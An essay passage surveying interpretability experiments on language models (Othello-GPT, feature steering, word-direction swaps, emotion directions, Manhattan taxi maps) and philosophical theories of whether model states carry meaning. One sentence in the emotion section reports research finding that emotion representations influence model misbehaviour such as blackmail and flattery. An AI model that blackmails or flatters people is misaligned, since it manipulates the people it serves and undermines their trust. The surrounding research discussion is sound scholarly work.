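Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, changed the internal states of a network that had learned the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

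Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves. Each of the 60 squares that players can fill was a token, such as "C5". The network's input didn't state that there was a board, that C5 is next to D5 or that discs change colour. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, the move it rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded every game opening with C5, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

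They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong, while slightly more complicated probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" got as few as 0.4% of the squares wrong.

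This is a sensible encoding of the board because the rule for legal moves is then the same on every turn. It resembles the representations in Pengi, which picked out a block of ice by its current role for the player. Agre and Chapman chose Pengi's roles, whereas Othello-GPT learned its roles in training. But "mine" is the researchers' label. The network predicts both players' moves and nobody trained it to win, so neither colour is its own in a sense that would have interested Haugeland.

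Suppose the player to move has a disc on E5, the opponent has one on D5, and C5 is empty. C5 is a legal move because it traps the disc on D5. If D5 held one of the player's own discs, C5 would trap nothing in that row. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified the disc on D5 as the other colour, and left the list of moves unchanged. If the network uses its internal board, it should stop predicting C5, unless C5 also traps a disc in another direction.

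They tested 1,000 positions that can arise in a game and 1,000 that can't. If the edited board allowed ten moves, for example, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted those it had wrongly included or left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 for the possible positions and from 2.59 to 0.06 for the impossible ones. The impossible positions are particularly good evidence, because the network can't have memorized what comes next in a position that no game reaches.

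Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a simple addition at each layer,

*x*′ = *x* + α*d*,

where *x* is the activation, *d* is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square, and α sets the size of the change. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned similar features of the board. Millière and Buckner also describe follow-up work in which shallow versions of the network did not use the internal board to choose moves.

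Even the original network does not always seem to need its internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the right moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most squares are full by then and the empty ones are more likely to be legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. But editing the board changed the predictions in late positions too, with only 0.11 errors on average, so the network probably uses both the board and a shortcut.

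Othello-GPT shows that a network trained on sequences can learn more than which tokens tend to follow which. But it is weak evidence about how much of everyday life a network can learn from text, because a list of Othello moves fully determines the board, while ordinary text leaves out most of the situation it describes. For example, a sentence about a roofer leaves out where the ladder is, how strong the wind is and almost everything else on the site.

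### Features in a language model

Li and colleagues knew that they were looking for a board. Nobody has a list of everything a language model might represent, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break activations down into recurring parts without any labels. It approximates each activation *h* as

*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

where *b* is a fixed vector, *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ, which is never negative, is how active that feature is. There are usually many more features than numbers in the activation. Training reduces the error of the approximation, but in the standard version it also penalises the total activity Σ *f*ᵢ, so that only a few features are active at once.

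Suppose that *h* is (4, 5), *b* is (1, 1) and there are three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The features have to supply the difference between *h* and *b*, which is (3, 4). They can do this exactly with 3 of the first feature and 4 of the second, or with 5 of the third. The first solution has a total activity of 7 and the second has 5, so the second has the smaller penalty. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is most active and try to identify what those passages have in common.

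The example also fits three features into two numbers, which researchers call superposition. A network can store more features than it has numbers by giving them overlapping directions, which works well as long as few are active at the same time.

Researchers can steer a model by adding a feature's direction to its activations, as Nanda and colleagues did with the Othello board. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they held this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the direction affects the model's answers in a way that fits what the feature responds to. Because the feature was held so far above its normal range, the result doesn't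 show how much the model relies on it in ordinary use, such as when someone asks for directions in San Francisco.

The features depend partly on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random starting weights learned different features. In one large comparison using Meta's Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features matched. In the invented example, an autoencoder with only the first two directions would reproduce the activation just as well as one with only the third. A list of features is therefore one way of dividing up the activations rather than an inventory of the model's concepts. The steering results are less affected by this, because adding the bridge direction changed what the model wrote, whatever features another autoencoder might have found.

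### From Dallas to Austin, and from spiders to ants

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could use a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the features involved in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found both a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a more direct one. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It used many of the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, along with others specific to each.

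Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, carried out many more such swaps on newer Claude models, using a different method. For each layer they calculated

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*,

which gives the average effect of a small change in that layer's activation *h* on the last layer's activations, at the same point in the text or later. They took the average over a thousand texts. From *J* they derived a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary, such as "spider". Moving an activation in that direction generally makes the model more likely to write "spider" at some point.

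In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the direction for it was active in the middle layers. The researchers measured how far the activation extended in the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

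The direction for "ant" might have partly encoded the number 6, in which case the swap would have supplied the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the unstated intermediate step with swaps of the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model identifies the animal first and then counts its legs. Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate step produced the new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

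A single direction can also affect several kinds of answer. When the researchers swapped France's direction for China's, the model answered separate questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved words whose directions were only weakly active before the swap. For numbers in particular, the model may rely on representations that the method can't find.

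In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then identified the passage as French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

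Dreyfus thought that skilled people act without consulting a description of what they are doing, even if they can give one when asked. Similarly, the model's fluent Spanish did not depend on the direction it used to name the language. But its writing could still have involved a representation of Spanish elsewhere in the activations.

In a more drastic experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at every point in the text, except those for words the model was about to write. The strongest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions nearly to zero, but hardly affected the model's ability to judge whether a review was positive or to find an answer in a text. They compare these directions to the global workspace, which, in one theory, the brain uses to make some information available for speech and reasoning. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists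 who helped develop the theory, discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

### Emotion concepts

Experiments on emotions matter more for Haugeland's claim than experiments on spiders. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They found a direction for each emotion by averaging the activations for its stories, subtracting the average over all the emotions, and removing patterns that also occurred in neutral text.

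Barenholtz could often tell which emotion such a story was about from its words alone, so the emotion directions might have represented only typical vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore changed a number in a message while keeping the wording nearly constant. In one message, the user had taken Tylenol for back pain, and the dose in milligrams ranged from safe to dangerous. The activity of the emotion directions changed with the dose.

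The researchers then asked the model to choose between 64 activities in pairs, and calculated an Elo score for each activity, as chess organisations do for players. On the usual scale, the probability that an activity with a lead of *D* points wins a comparison is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. For half of the activities, the researchers added an emotion direction to the activations for the words describing the activity. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. If two activities started with equal scores, the one changed would then win about 77% of comparisons between them with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile" added.

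So the model's representations of emotions affect its choices as well as its descriptions of other people. Sofroniew and colleagues report that these representations also affect misbehaviour such as blackmail and flattery. They call these states functional emotions and stress that having them doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

The result on preferences has at least two readings. A person might turn down a dinner invitation because she is in a hostile mood, or because her hosts seem hostile. Since the researchers changed the activations for the activity itself, the model may have come to represent formatting a spreadsheet as hostile, and rejected it for that reason. This would change how the model represented the activity without changing anything like a mood.

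Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the directions follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, no matter who has it. They found no lasting pattern of activity for the emotions of the Assistant, the character the model answers as, although the model could keep track of them by attending to earlier activations. The embarrassment in Haugeland's rat story belonged to a particular woman, who would still be embarrassed when she next met the people who applauded. The experiments did not identify anyone to whom the model's emotion concepts belong in this way.

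The workspace study supports the same conclusion. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active word directions while Sonnet 4.5 was describing its own stream of consciousness, its language became detached and mechanical. The removal had the same effect when the model described how a woman feels on opening a letter from someone she has not heard from in years. The model apparently uses the same resources to describe its own supposed experience and an imaginary person's, so its fluent descriptions of its own experience are poor evidence that it has any.

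### Maps that fail on a detour

A network can have an internal state that affects its behaviour and still act as if it had badly misunderstood its surroundings. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or south-west, and the network had to predict the next turn. Its top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and a probe could usually identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal state.

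Vafa and colleagues argue that legal next moves are weak evidence. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, although it has no information about the discs. A stricter test compares two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Any sequence of turns that is possible after one route must be possible after the other. A perfect map scores 1 on this test. The network trained on the shortest routes scored 0.10, and one trained on random routes scored 0.50.

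The researchers also drew the map implied by the second network's routes. It contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would need flyovers to cross neighbouring streets. The researchers then tested detours by forcing the networks to take the least probable legal turn. When they did this 1% of the time, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 66%. At 10% it fell to 6%. The network trained on random routes did much better, but it still failed on about half of its trips when they forced three turns out of four.

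Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a map inside that second network after all. They could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also changed the network's internal representation of that position by subtracting the direction for the true position and adding the direction for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the network then chose the turn that would have been right from the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of tests with the directions for random intersections.

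Beckmann and colleagues traced the bad routes to superposition. The network represents thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in its internal states, and on long, unusual trips the signal for the true position weakens. The signal for another intersection can then dominate, and the network outputs a turn that would be legal there. When they kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The score on the test with two routes rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, so this fix leaves much of the weakness in place. The network trained on shortest routes was much worse. They could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections from its internal states, so the original verdict still looks right for that network.

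The car wash question raised the same problem, because a model may have the information it needs and fail to use it. Someone trying to explain or repair a failure has good reason to care whether the model contains a map. But the empirical claim is about performance, so it concerns the situation of passengers stuck on a detour, who have no such reason to care.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report another negative result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They tested whether a network trained on planetary orbits had learned Newton's mechanics by giving it a small amount of new data and examining how it extrapolated. The network predicted orbits well, but it did not apply Newton's law when they adapted it to predict forces. Kepler also described the orbits accurately without that law, so the network may still have learned something true about how planets move, even though it had not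 learned the principle that would have carried over to the new task.

Some networks seem to rely on many narrow rules. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which different neurons respond to patterns such as numbers within a certain range. This counts against the idea that a model that answers correctly must have learned a general method. It conflicts less with Dreyfus's account of skill, because he thought people also cope with most situations without a theory. But he doubted that a fixed stock of responses could adapt when something new became relevant, and the detours are a small example of that difficulty.

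### The 1988 claims about hidden units

Dreyfus and Dreyfus made two claims about networks like Hinton's. The first was that most hidden units have no everyday interpretation, which was a good guess about single units. The taxi network has 1,600 numbers in each activation and directions for 4,516 intersections, and 244 dimensions capture 90% of the variation among these directions. Each number therefore helps encode many intersections and doesn't stand for any one of them. The network still represents intersections through combinations of numbers, and changing a combination moves the taxi.

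Much of what language models compute may still have no everyday name. Gurnee and colleagues found that their word directions accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activations, and that the features outside them were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping. Their method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it misses some that people could name. The word directions it finds, however, have a large effect on the model's answers. In another set of two-step questions, the researchers split the representation of the unstated step into the part made up of word directions and the rest. Swapping the first part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, although it contained only 10% to 15% of the variation. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when they also held the word directions fixed.

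The Dreyfuses also claimed that if a network learned one more fact, the interpretation of at least some units would change. Beckmann and colleagues tracked a smaller taxi network during training and found changes of this kind. At first, its directions mainly grouped intersections by which turns were legal there. Later, they distinguished individual intersections, although the groups largely remained.

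Further training seems to leave much of a language model's internal workings unchanged. In 2024, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues reported that a Llama model and versions of it with further training used essentially the same mechanism to track which object was in which box, though the further-trained versions used it more effectively. Gurnee and colleagues compared a Claude model before and after its training as an assistant. After that training, words for reactions such as empathy or concern about safety became active while the model was still reading the user's message. Because their method labels every direction with a word, it is better at detecting when a concept becomes active in new places than when a direction loses its old meaning.

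The closest test of what the Dreyfuses wrote would be to teach a model a single new fact and then check which of its features had changed. None of these experiments did that. But a change in features would not be enough to support the Dreyfuses' conclusion that the units had never stood for fixed features of the domain. The taxi network's directions first picked out kinds of intersection and later particular intersections, and both are features of Manhattan.

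## Whether internal representations amount to grasping a meaning

Swapping one internal state for another can show what a model uses to produce an answer. Concluding that the state means something also requires a theory of what gives a state or a word its meaning. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several such theories for language models but disagree about which facts matter.

We can compare the theories by applying each to the same imaginary finding and asking whether the model has grasped what "hammer" means. Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that is active for "hammer", for the French and German words, and for "the thing you drive nails in with", but not when "hammer" means the bone in the ear. When they swap it for the direction for "saw", the model writes about cutting instead of nails. The experiments on spiders and on the Golden Gate Bridge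 gave similar results.

### The octopus and the coconut

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form, meaning the marks or sounds of a language, has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between a form and what somebody intends to communicate with it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, retell the best-known example, in which an octopus eavesdrops on two people on land and learns to use their words correctly, but never sees what they are talking about. If it has to work out which object is a coconut, neither its skill with the word "coconut" nor its knowledge of which words usually occur nearby helps, because it has never come across the things those words stand for.

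An octopus that had listened to roofers could say that hammers drive nails and still be unable to pick out the hammer in a toolbox. Finding a hammer direction in its brain would not change Bender and Koller's conclusion, because their argument is about what any system could learn from such input.

The octopus clearly cannot pick out the things words refer to, but knowing a meaning may not consist in that ability. Many people who understand the word "spleen" could not find one on a tray of organs. The argument also applies only to systems trained on linguistic form alone, and many current models are also trained on images and can label a hammer in a photograph.

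### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill argue that a word's meaning depends mostly on its conceptual role, which is how the concept relates to other concepts, rather than on the objects the word picks out. "Justice" has no object to point at, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although there are none. They can also imagine postage stamps made of glass, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that ants make out of scent. Nobody considered all these cases when learning the word. The concept of a postage stamp is related to payment, letters and delivery, so when credit cards became a way to pay, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

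"Hammer" fits Piantadosi and Hill's theory well. A hammer's head may be steel or rubber, and some hammers run on compressed air, but they all share a relation to blows and to the things people strike. Heidegger's account of equipment starts from the same kind of relations, but his chain of relations ends with somebody who needs shelter. For Piantadosi and Hill, "shelter" would be another concept in the network.

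On their theory, nobody can tell what a model's words mean from its design, training data or training objective. Researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another, so interpretability supplies the right kind of evidence. The hammer direction would count as evidence that the model grasps the word's meaning if changing it also changed what the model concluded about nails and the work to be done.

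Piantadosi and Hill compare a model learning these relations from text to an astronomer working out gravity from the moon's movements. Human concepts produced the text, just as gravity produced the movements, so a learner may be able to work back to the concepts. They also cite a 1980 result by Norman Packard and colleagues, who showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with several dimensions from a record of a single dimension. This shows how hard it is to say in advance what a learner can't recover from text, though it doesn't prove that text is enough.

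Piantadosi and Hill treat reference, the connection between a word and what it picks out, as one optional part of a conceptual role. On this view, the octopus has only part of the meaning of "coconut". People who talked about water before anyone knew it was H₂O were in a similar position, and their word still had meaning.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) objects that a pattern of relations does not determine its own interpretation. Its example is the word "and", which looks like the best case for conceptual roles. In the truth table for "and", the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The same table also describes an electrical gate, with 1 for high voltage and 0 for low.

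The difficulty arises even within logic. If 1 stands for "true", the table describes "and". If 1 stands for "false", it describes "or", because the output is then true whenever at least one input is true. Adding "not" to the system doesn't settle which reading is right, because "not" exchanges 1 and 0 on both. Logicians express the underlying symmetry as

a ∧ b = ¬(¬a ∨ ¬b),

where ∧ is "and", ∨ is "or" and ¬ is "not".

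A network of thousands of concepts is much less symmetrical than this. It would be hard to reinterpret "hammer" as "saw" without upsetting its relations to "nail" and "cut". But nothing guarantees that only one interpretation fits the whole network, so something besides the relations may have to connect "hammer" to actual hammers.

### Structure that matches the world

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard argued in 2022 that the structure of a model's representations can itself connect words to things. Words that people use together tend to name things that occur together, so a model's vectors end up arranged much like the things themselves. If the two arrangements are similar enough, one can line them up with few or no examples. Søgaard imagines a radio that picks up talk shows and has a camera with a single pixel. From the talk shows it learns that people use "violet" much as they use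 "purple" and differently from "yellow". The colours that the camera registers have a similar arrangement, so the radio can match words to colours by finding the best fit between the two, even though nobody has ever named a colour in front of the camera.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, reply that Søgaard has merely renamed syntax as semantics. They compare this to defining flying as moving in the air, then jumping up and down and claiming to fly. On their view, a spoken sentence has its structure because the speaker intends something by it. Writing preserves the structure but loses the direct connection to the speaker's intention, so a reader has to interpret the text to restore the meaning. A model, they argue, learns only the structure. They also point out that Søgaard's radio is supposed to want to learn about colours, and deny that a machine could ever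 have a will.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that a book about roofing understands nothing, however well organised it is. But a model also uses its structure to produce new answers, as it did when Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant". Landgrebe and Smith can call this syntax too, but then they need to explain why the same isn't true of neurons, which also pass on signals without interpreting them. They answer that nobody can model consciousness or the will mathematically, which is a much more controversial claim. In their reply to Søgaard, they refer readers to a separate book for the argument.

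Søgaard's theory works less well for "hammer" than for "violet". Colours have a compact arrangement that a camera can also register. Hammers resemble mallets in use, axes in shape and saws in where people keep them, and no single instrument registers all these similarities.

Similarity is also not enough for representation. A house resembles its plan as much as the plan resembles the house, but the house doesn't represent the plan. Something else must explain why the model's hammer direction is about hammers.

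### A history of selection

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain an internal state's meaning by how the state came about. They separate five kinds of grounding that people often confuse: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. Their main concern is referential grounding, which connects a state to the thing it is about without relying on anyone's interpretation. They argue that some language models have it because these models stand in the right causal and historical relations to the world.

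Part of their argument, which Beckmann and Queloz summarise, uses the idea of a function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so pumping is the heart's function. Similarly, training keeps the internal states that improve a model's output. If it kept the hammer direction because the direction tracked hammers, then tracking hammers is its function, and the model would be making a mistake if the direction became active for a mallet. Correlation alone can't explain why this would be a mistake, because it doesn't distinguish a mistaken response to mallets from a correct response to a wider category that includes them.

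It isn't clear which function training selects for. In the first stage, a state improves the output by helping to predict text, so the direction's function may be only to predict what people write about hammers. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the case is strongest for models trained further on human feedback. If the raters know about hammers, this training favours states that fit the facts. But raters can only reward what they believe, so if most of them thought a heavier hammer was always better, training would favour states that fit that opinion.

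On this theory, neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference, so a model trained only on text might refer to hammers and one trained on images might not. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand anything, so *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what is gained by showing that a model's states are grounded. The gain is limited but real, because if the hammer direction is about hammers, we can then ask how much the model grasps about them.

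Research on activations can establish only part of what this theory requires. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as a trained model. Every probe and intervention would give the same results in both networks. But only the trained network's hammer direction would have a history of selection, so on this theory only that direction would be about hammers.

### Words and the community they come from

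Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, consider the history of the words. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They also imagine Luke, who has just read the same sentence and knows nothing else about Peano, sending it to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved this.

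Luke's one substantial belief about Peano is true only of Gödel, so it can't be what connects the name to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen say the name is connected to Peano because Luke got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. This is a form of externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Hilary Putnam argued for it with the example of someone who can't tell an elm from a beech. If she points to an elm and says "This is a beech", her statement is false, because her word refers to whatever experts call beeches.

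A model's training text also has such a history. Mandelkern and Linzen compare the model to Izzy, an imaginary man who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends his replies. If Izzy learns to converse normally, most people would agree that he can refer to Peano, even though he has never seen or heard anyone.

Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have shown that language models belong to a speech community. Membership may require an intention to use words as other people do, though that intention must be simple enough for a young child to have. They leave open whether models can have such an intention.

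If a model does belong to the linguistic community, its word "hammer" refers to hammers whether or not anyone finds a direction for hammers in its internal representations. But a speaker can refer to hammers while grasping little of what the word means. Someone who knows only that a hammer is some kind of tool refers to hammers when she asks "What is a hammer?", even though she wouldn't know what to do about one that was too heavy.

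### What the speaker intends

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. But they think a speaker must intend to use a word with its existing meaning, and they cite an example from Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark does not refer to the emperor when using it for the aardvark.

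They also argue that a speaker's intentions determine which of several meanings she expresses. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she has seen the animal, but everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention determined what she said, even though a more natural interpretation was available.

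The same applies to "This hammer is too heavy". Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a boy of 130 cm may be tall for a five-year-old but not for a human being, and that the speaker's intention determines the comparison. Likewise, a hammer may be too heavy for small nails or for a tired arm. On their view, if a model writes the sentence without intending either comparison, there is no fact about what it has said. They extend this to all words, because any sound or mark could have had a different meaning, and a speaker must be following one set of conventions rather than another.

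The intention need not be conscious. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the cricket bat, and she means the animal if her concept of the animal explains her words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have anything similar. They say a model gives "bat" the same vector whether the word refers to the animal or the cricket bat. They add that nothing in a transformer would indicate whether its numbers encoded English, amino acids or the brain activity of a fish.

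The claim about "bat" is true only of the network's starting vector for the word. Attention then adjusts the activation to fit the passage, as it does for "bank" beside "river". Researchers could therefore look for the kind of intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe. They could find the states for small nails and a tired arm, swap them, and check whether the model suggests taking a rest instead of fetching a lighter hammer. If it did, an internal state would explain which of the two the model went on to write about.

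Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the state is still not a concept of nails or arms. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If everything else stayed the same, a model trained on English\* would have the same weights as one trained on English. This is possible only if the meanings of many words shift together. If "hammer" alone meant coffee, people would write about drinking hammers, and the model would learn different weights.

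With that qualification, the example shows that a model's weights do not determine what its words refer to. But externalists say the same about people. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid people call "water" is not H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, speakers there would have had the same beliefs as speakers here, but their word would have referred to a different liquid. English\* is therefore a reason to include history in a theory of reference, not a special difficulty for language models.

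Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning that readers find in a model's output "ersatz meaning". Readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text, which can be useful. For example, someone who asks whether any mammals can fly and gets an answer about bats learns something by assuming that "bats" refers to the animals.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald think the output has more meaning than this. They compare models to photocopiers, which produce meaningful pages without intending anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopy of *Silent Spring* keeps the meaning Rachel Carson gave the book because the machine barely alters the text. A model often writes sentences that nobody has written before, so anyone who makes the comparison has to explain how meaning survives when the model recombines text.

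### Three levels of understanding

Most of these theories are about whether a model's words or states have meaning. Beckmann and Queloz instead study understanding, which they think consists in grasping connections. They describe three levels of it and look for the corresponding mechanisms inside models.

Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. The main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because it responds to the bridge under many descriptions and affects what the model writes. Another example is a feature for eyes, which responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley and to computer code that draws eyes.

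State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts according to facts about the world. A model's weights can link the Golden Gate Bridge to San Francisco, so that activating the feature for one activates the feature for the other. Beckmann and Queloz use Othello-GPT to show that a network can also keep this information up to date. A version trained on championship games was even sensitive to squares far from the next move, as expert players are.

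Principled understanding unifies many facts under a rule. One example is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to do addition in which the count returns to 0 after 112, much as a clock starts again after 12. The answer to 55 + 71 is therefore 126 − 113 = 13. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. Training also penalised large weights, and after about 10,000 passes through the examples the network got nearly all the new sums right.

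The researchers found that the network was treating each number *n* as an angle, 2π*kn*/113, where *k* is a whole number. It combined the angles α and β for the two numbers using the rule

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and the matching rule for sines. On a circle of 113 steps, 126 steps end in the same place as 13, so the network does not have to subtract 113 separately. For the sum of *a* and *b*, it gives each possible answer *c* a score based on

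cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

This score is highest when *c* is correct. The network adds the scores for five values of *k*, which makes the correct answer stand out from its neighbours.

Beckmann and Queloz do not count every general mechanism as principled understanding. An induction head, for example, completes repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" occurs early in a text, the head helps the model write "Jordan" after the next "Michael". It works for any pair of words but does not unify any facts.

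The imaginary hammer direction would be evidence of conceptual understanding. State-of-the-world understanding would also require the model to represent that the lighter hammer is in the van, and to update this when somebody moves the hammer. Principled understanding would require something like a rule relating weight, force and tiredness, which the model also applied to an unfamiliar tool. Beckmann and Queloz report no such finding about tools.

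Beckmann and Queloz also think that models contain a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms working in parallel. They compare a model to an enormous committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and seldom consult one another. To add 36 and 59, Claude combined one mechanism that put the answer near 92 with others that worked out the final digits. When a model judges an argument, a mechanism that checks the argument's form may have less influence than others that respond to its content. One model was less likely to accept a valid argument if the premises were that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at overriding them in favour of a simpler explanation.

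They also doubt that models are good at discovering new principles after training, and cite the ARC-AGI puzzles, where a solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. That evidence is now dated, because scores on the first version of the puzzles have risen sharply since the early language models.

Beckmann and Queloz show how to look for understanding inside a model if understanding consists in grasping connections. Haugeland could accept all their findings and still say the model does not understand, because none of these connections matters to it.

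### What a holist can say about these findings

A practical holist can say that the findings are irrelevant because the background is not made of representations. On Dreyfus's account, a roofer can make sense of maps and statements only because she already has skills that are neither maps nor statements. Finding a hammer direction in a model would then be like finding one more sentence about hammers, and researchers could find any number of such directions without finding the background.

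Critics can fairly object that no discovery inside a model could count against this response. A constitutive claim can survive this objection, because a philosopher can support it with arguments about what understanding is. But a holist who treats all of a model's successes as irrelevant can't then use its mistakes, such as advice to walk to the car wash, as evidence that the background is missing.

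A less obvious weakness of the response is that if a background can consist of dispositions that aren't representations, a language model might have one too. Most of a model's weights don't represent anything by themselves, but together they dispose it to respond in certain ways. The holist would need to explain what makes a roofer's dispositions different, and would probably have to mention her body or what she cares about.

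Alternatively, a holist can accept that the findings refute Dreyfus's view that a system needs human skills and concerns to organise what it knows so that the relevant part comes up at the right time. Language models have at least some of this organisation. Their activations for a word depend on the passage, and their concepts affect one another in sensible ways. Since the models have no needs or human body, they are a counterexample to his view, and there is no need to ask whether their organisation is real.

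This is a good argument against the empirical claim as far as organisation goes, although the mix of mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe suggests that the organisation is patchy. It doesn't refute the constitutive claim, which allows for organisation without understanding. The organisation may also depend indirectly on a background, since Piantadosi and Hill themselves say that human concepts produced the text from which models learn. A recording of a violin sonata preserves much of its musical organisation, but it doesn't show that the sonata could have existed without musicians. The comparison is imperfect, since a model can respond to situations that no writer described, but it shows why needs can be absent from the model without being absent from the whole process.

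A holist can also separate sensitivity to relevance from commitment and concern. Researchers can test a model for the first, while the other two may be missing or may need other evidence. In Beckmann and Queloz's example, a model processes the phrase "A scared, winged creature". Attention can bring information about "scared" and "winged" to the word "creature", which makes "darts" a more probable continuation than "debates". An intervention can test whether the model uses that information. Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion concepts that followed whichever character was relevant at the time, but their experiments did not show that anything mattered to the model. A holist who separates the questions can accept both results.

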